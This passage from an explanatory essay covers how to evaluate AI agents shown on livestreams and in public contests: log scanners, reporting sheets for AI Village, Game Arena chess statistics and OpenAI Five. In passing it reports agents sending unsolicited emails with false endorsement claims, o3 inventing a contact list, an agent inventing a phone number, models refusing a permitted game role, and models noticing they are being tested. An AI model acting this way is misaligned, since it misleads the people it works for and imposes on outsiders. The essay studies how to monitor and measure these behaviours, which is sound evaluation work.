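Next, the researchers narrowed their general question to how often agents refused, which they could answer from the text. The fifth step is to build a scanner, meaning any automatic method for finding a pattern. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because models phrase refusals in different ways. The researchers replaced it with a language model that sorted each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, this model sometimes began solving the hacking exercise instead of grading the log, so they clarified its instructions.

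The sixth step is to compare the scanner's labels with labels from people, ideally people who haven't seen the scanner's answers. This gives the scanner's precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall, which is the share of real cases that it flags. The last step is to analyze statistically how the pattern varies between models or conditions.

The Village's search for deception shows why recall matters. Tekofsky's team found 64 cases in 109,000 summaries but didn't report how many it might have missed. Suppose the team read 300 random summaries that the search hadn't flagged and found no deception. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of the unflagged summaries could contain deception, which would be about 1,090 missed cases, or 17 times the number it found. To show that it had probably missed fewer cases than it had found, the team would need to read about 5,100 random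 unflagged summaries without finding any deception.

For behaviour this rare, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and having people review what it flags. In the Village, the broad scanner could flag every report of completed work, and a person or a second scanner could check those reports against the screenshots. The review would still miss anything the broad scanner overlooked, but people wouldn't have to read thousands of summaries about scrolling.

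Reading logs can also reveal faults in the test. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, in which researchers discovered only later that some error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". This showed models that they were in a test. A badly named folder could give a Village agent the same clue, and nobody outside the team would know unless the logs included the folder's name.

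### How well two streams follow the recommendations

The table shows the two best-known streams' scores on each recommendation, with 2 for following it, 1 for following it in part, and 0 for no known public evidence of following it. The scores are judgments, and the operators may keep unpublished records.

| Recommendation | Claude Plays Pokémon | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| State what the run measures | 1: long-term play, but no definition of success beyond the game | 1: a broad purpose, but most goals have no set measure |
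| Record interventions | 1: known harness changes, no full public list | 1: public messages and a list of changes, but no record of outreach refusals |
| Analyse and release logs | 1: visible reasoning, mostly analysed by viewers | 2: many analyses, with data for approved researchers |
| Monitor in real time | 1: viewers can watch, no known system for flagging problems | 1: staff watch and approve outreach, but miss a lot |
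| Do dry runs | 2: months of private tests | 1: some testing of the harness |
| Report cost | 0: no known figure | 2: monthly computing cost |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 8 |

The totals measure how well the operators report, so they can't show which stream provides better evidence. Anthropic could gain two points by publishing the cost of every Pokémon run, but that wouldn't explain why Claude got stuck in Victory Road. A clear statement of what success would show is more useful, because it prevents the kind of dispute that followed the C compiler.

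Monitoring also matters less for a game, because Claude harms no real people if it misbehaves in *Pokémon Red*. The Village's agents, by contrast, tried to send about 300 emails before anyone noticed a problem. Kapoor and colleagues cite those emails as a reason to have a second agent watch the first. Even a crude monitor would probably have caught most of them, since it would only have had to look for unsolicited emails and claims of endorsement.

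### A reporting sheet for the AI Village

An operator could follow most of this advice on a single page and update it whenever the conditions change. The sheet below describes the Village in June 2026, because Binksmith published a detailed account that month. Most entries come from that account, and the rest come from AI Digest's description of its dataset. The Village has since grown and now runs longer each day.

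| Item | AI Village, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operator | AI Digest, a charity project |
| What the stream measures | Capabilities, tendencies and social behaviour in varied real-world settings |
| What would count as success | Depends on the goal, usually not defined in advance |
| Agents | More than 15, normally one copy of each model |
| Runs | One continuous run since April 2025, with a few separate comparisons |
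| Task and length | Usually a new goal each Monday, for one week |
| Hours | 20 a week, 10am to 2pm Pacific time on weekdays |
| Harness | General-purpose and nearly the same for all agents, code not public |
| Prompts | Structure described, exact text not released |
| Starting memory | Each agent's own notes from all earlier goals |
| Tools and accounts | Linux computer, internet, Google and GitHub accounts, a shared token for publishing websites |
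| Human messages | One to launch each goal, then about one to four a week, all visible in the chat |
| Human approval | Required before contacting strangers, number of refusals not published |
| Audience access | No posting in the chat, but outsiders can email agents |
| Changes during the run | Dated public list |
| Monitoring | Staff, who say that they miss a great deal, no automatic monitor described |
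| Dry runs | Harness tested, no rehearsal of goals described |
| Cost | About $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure, staff not included |
| Logs | Public replays, full dataset for approved researchers |
| Predictions made in advance | None known |

Most of the blanks would be easy to fill. For each goal, the operators could write one sentence defining success and another predicting the result. For the 2026 fundraiser, they might have written that they would judge the agents by the money raised and expected more than in 2025. They would then have had to report that the agents failed by that measure before arguing that the websites and the video showed greater ability.

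The number of refused outreach requests would help too, since it would show how much of the agents' restraint came from humans. The exact prompts are harder to release, because an outsider who knew them could write more convincing traps for the agents, and a company could imitate the Village in training. AI Digest could instead let an independent researcher read the prompts and check whether anything in them would explain a published result.

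### Streamed chess, with the ranking done elsewhere

Operators who want to rank models need more than a reporting sheet. They need to test every model many times under the same rules. Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle (a Google-owned site for data science competitions) opened in August 2025, combines this with a broadcast. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, models play one another at strategy games through harnesses whose code is public.

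The opening broadcast was a chess knockout between eight models, with well-known players as commentators. Each match had up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. A knockout is exciting to watch but a poor way to rank models, because half are eliminated after one match, and a good model can meet the best one in the first round. Google therefore based the ranking on a separate contest in which every model played every other model many times.

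Kaggle had planned over a hundred games for each pair of models, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes it as later reporting more than 40. Eight models make 28 pairs, so they played at least 1,120 games, compared with about 28 in the knockout. If two models are equally good and never draw, the margin of error on one model's share of wins is about 49 percentage points after four games and about 15 after 40. A model that plays 40 games against each of seven rivals plays 280 in all, which reduces the margin on its overall share to about 6 points.

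OpenAI's o3 won the knockout. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that it won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against Grok 4. Four wins in a row rule out only win rates below about 47%, so the final alone barely showed that o3 was the better player. The longer contest gave o3 an estimated rating of 1686 and Grok 1395. Under the Elo system, which chess players use, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

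1 / (1 + 10^(−(1686 − 1395)/400)) ≈ 84%.

Ignoring draws, a player with an 84% chance of winning each game wins four in a row about half the time. The streamed result was therefore ordinary for two models this far apart in skill, but viewers could only know that from games they hadn't watched.

In February 2026, Google added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena. Werewolf is a party game in which some players secretly form a hostile team and the rest try to identify them. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess and Werewolf rankings. Google broadcast three days of matches with expert commentary, with the poker final on the last day. Comparing models at poker takes far more games than at chess because the cards add so much luck. Big Al (2026), in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*, relays the title of an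 interview, which gives the number of hands as 900,000.

Google helps run a contest that its own models lead, so outsiders have a reason to check it. They can look for bias in its harness code, which is public, unlike the Village's. Newer models have appeared since February, so the rankings are weak evidence of which company is ahead now.

The fixed rules also removed much of what made the Village's chess tournament interesting. Models in Game Arena's first chess contest received only text and had no tools, so none could open Stockfish. This makes the ranking a much better measure of chess skill, but it can't show which models would cheat. Werewolf has a similar limit. Kelly argues that it lets researchers study deception safely, and it can measure how skilfully a model lies when the rules require it. The Village's much smaller egg game showed that Sonnet 4.6 would refuse the role of saboteur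 and that Sonnet 4.5 would then copy the refusal.

Evaluators can repeat runs and still study the logs. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), which is not a stream, models have an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, and each model gets five runs under the same rules. GPT-6 Astra came first, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 37 and 39 out of 100, which McPheeters treats as a tie. With one run each, these three would probably have been ranked. McPheeters also found from the logs that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against strong opponents. Establishing this took many runs, though a viewer might have guessed it from one.

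### What OpenAI Five gained from 7,257 games

Public contests of this kind are older than language model agents. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system trained to play the team game *Dota 2*, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none in front of a live audience. Two wins alone rule out only win rates below about 22%.

OpenAI then let the public play against the system online for a few days, and the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Because most of the opponents were amateurs, this large sample gives a precise estimate of how reliably the system beat ordinary players. The two games against OG are still better evidence that it could beat champions.

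Opening the contest to everyone also meant it could still produce surprises. OpenAI reported 42 losses to 29 teams, so at least one team beat the system more than once. Some teams may have found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly, which OG had little chance to do in two games. Thousands of people trying their own ideas against a fixed opponent can test it in ways its developers wouldn't think of, much as Twitch viewers do with Neuro-sama's filter.

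The test was very narrow, however. OpenAI had trained the system only for *Dota 2*, and both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. The matches produced excellent evidence about one skill, but the system couldn't misunderstand its goal, email a stranger, decide that its computer was hostile or write anything like Gemini's manifesto.

### Training to the test, cost and surprise

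The rules that make a test repeatable also make it easier to train for. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some platforms for testing models are also platforms for training them. Game Arena's public code lets outsiders check the contest, but it also lets any company train its models for it. Google argues that games stay useful because opponents improve along with the models. This keeps the contest difficult, but a company could still win by training its model on chess, and the ranking would then be weaker evidence of general planning ability.

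A reporting sheet carries much less of this risk because it doesn't produce a score to improve. The Village could keep changing its goals and still record what each one was meant to show. Shadow evaluations avoid the problem by using each unpublished question only once, but their organisers have to keep finding new questions and willing experts.

Small operators have a stronger objection. A hobbyist who streams a model playing Pokémon can't pay for 95 runs, and may not have time to analyse months of logs. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) notes that defining good tasks, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims takes real work. It recommends sharing tasks and tools so that new evaluators don't have to start from scratch. Sharing would help with the software, but operators would still need people to read the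 logs.

The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the claim. If someone says that an agent finished a game, it is reasonable to ask them to spend an hour filling in a one-page sheet. Someone who claims that one model is better than another should have to show repeated runs in a shared harness, as the PokéAgent competition did with *Pokémon Emerald*. A company with Anthropic's or Google's resources has little excuse for leaving the sheet blank, while a hobbyist could simply write "one run, harness changed throughout".

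Rules could also make streams duller. An operator who has promised to measure fundraising may ignore a strange argument between two agents, or stop it because it interferes with the measurement. The iPhone trial suggests this isn't inevitable, since its researchers defined their question beforehand and still noticed the invented phone number and the agent's cost-cutting. They noticed these because they kept full logs and treated reading them as part of the work.

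Live monitoring is more likely to prevent surprising behavior. If a second agent had corrected Gemini the first time it blamed a bug, nobody would have seen the belief grow over a year. A monitor could alert the operators and let them decide whether to intervene, and automatically block only actions that affect outsiders, such as sending an unsolicited email. Operators would lose a few revealing incidents, but only ones that would have imposed on people like Rob Pike.

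The Village could also test agents separately from its broadcast, as Google does with its ranking. It could keep its main stream open-ended and run fresh copies of an agent off stream when something on the stream raises a question worth answering. At almost $8 an hour each, ten copies working on a 20-hour goal would cost about $1,600, less than the Village spends in a week at its June 2026 budget. If none of the ten invented a contact list, the team could rule out a rate above about 26% for that goal. If four did, the team would know that o3's invented list was not a rare accident and could spend more to find the cause.
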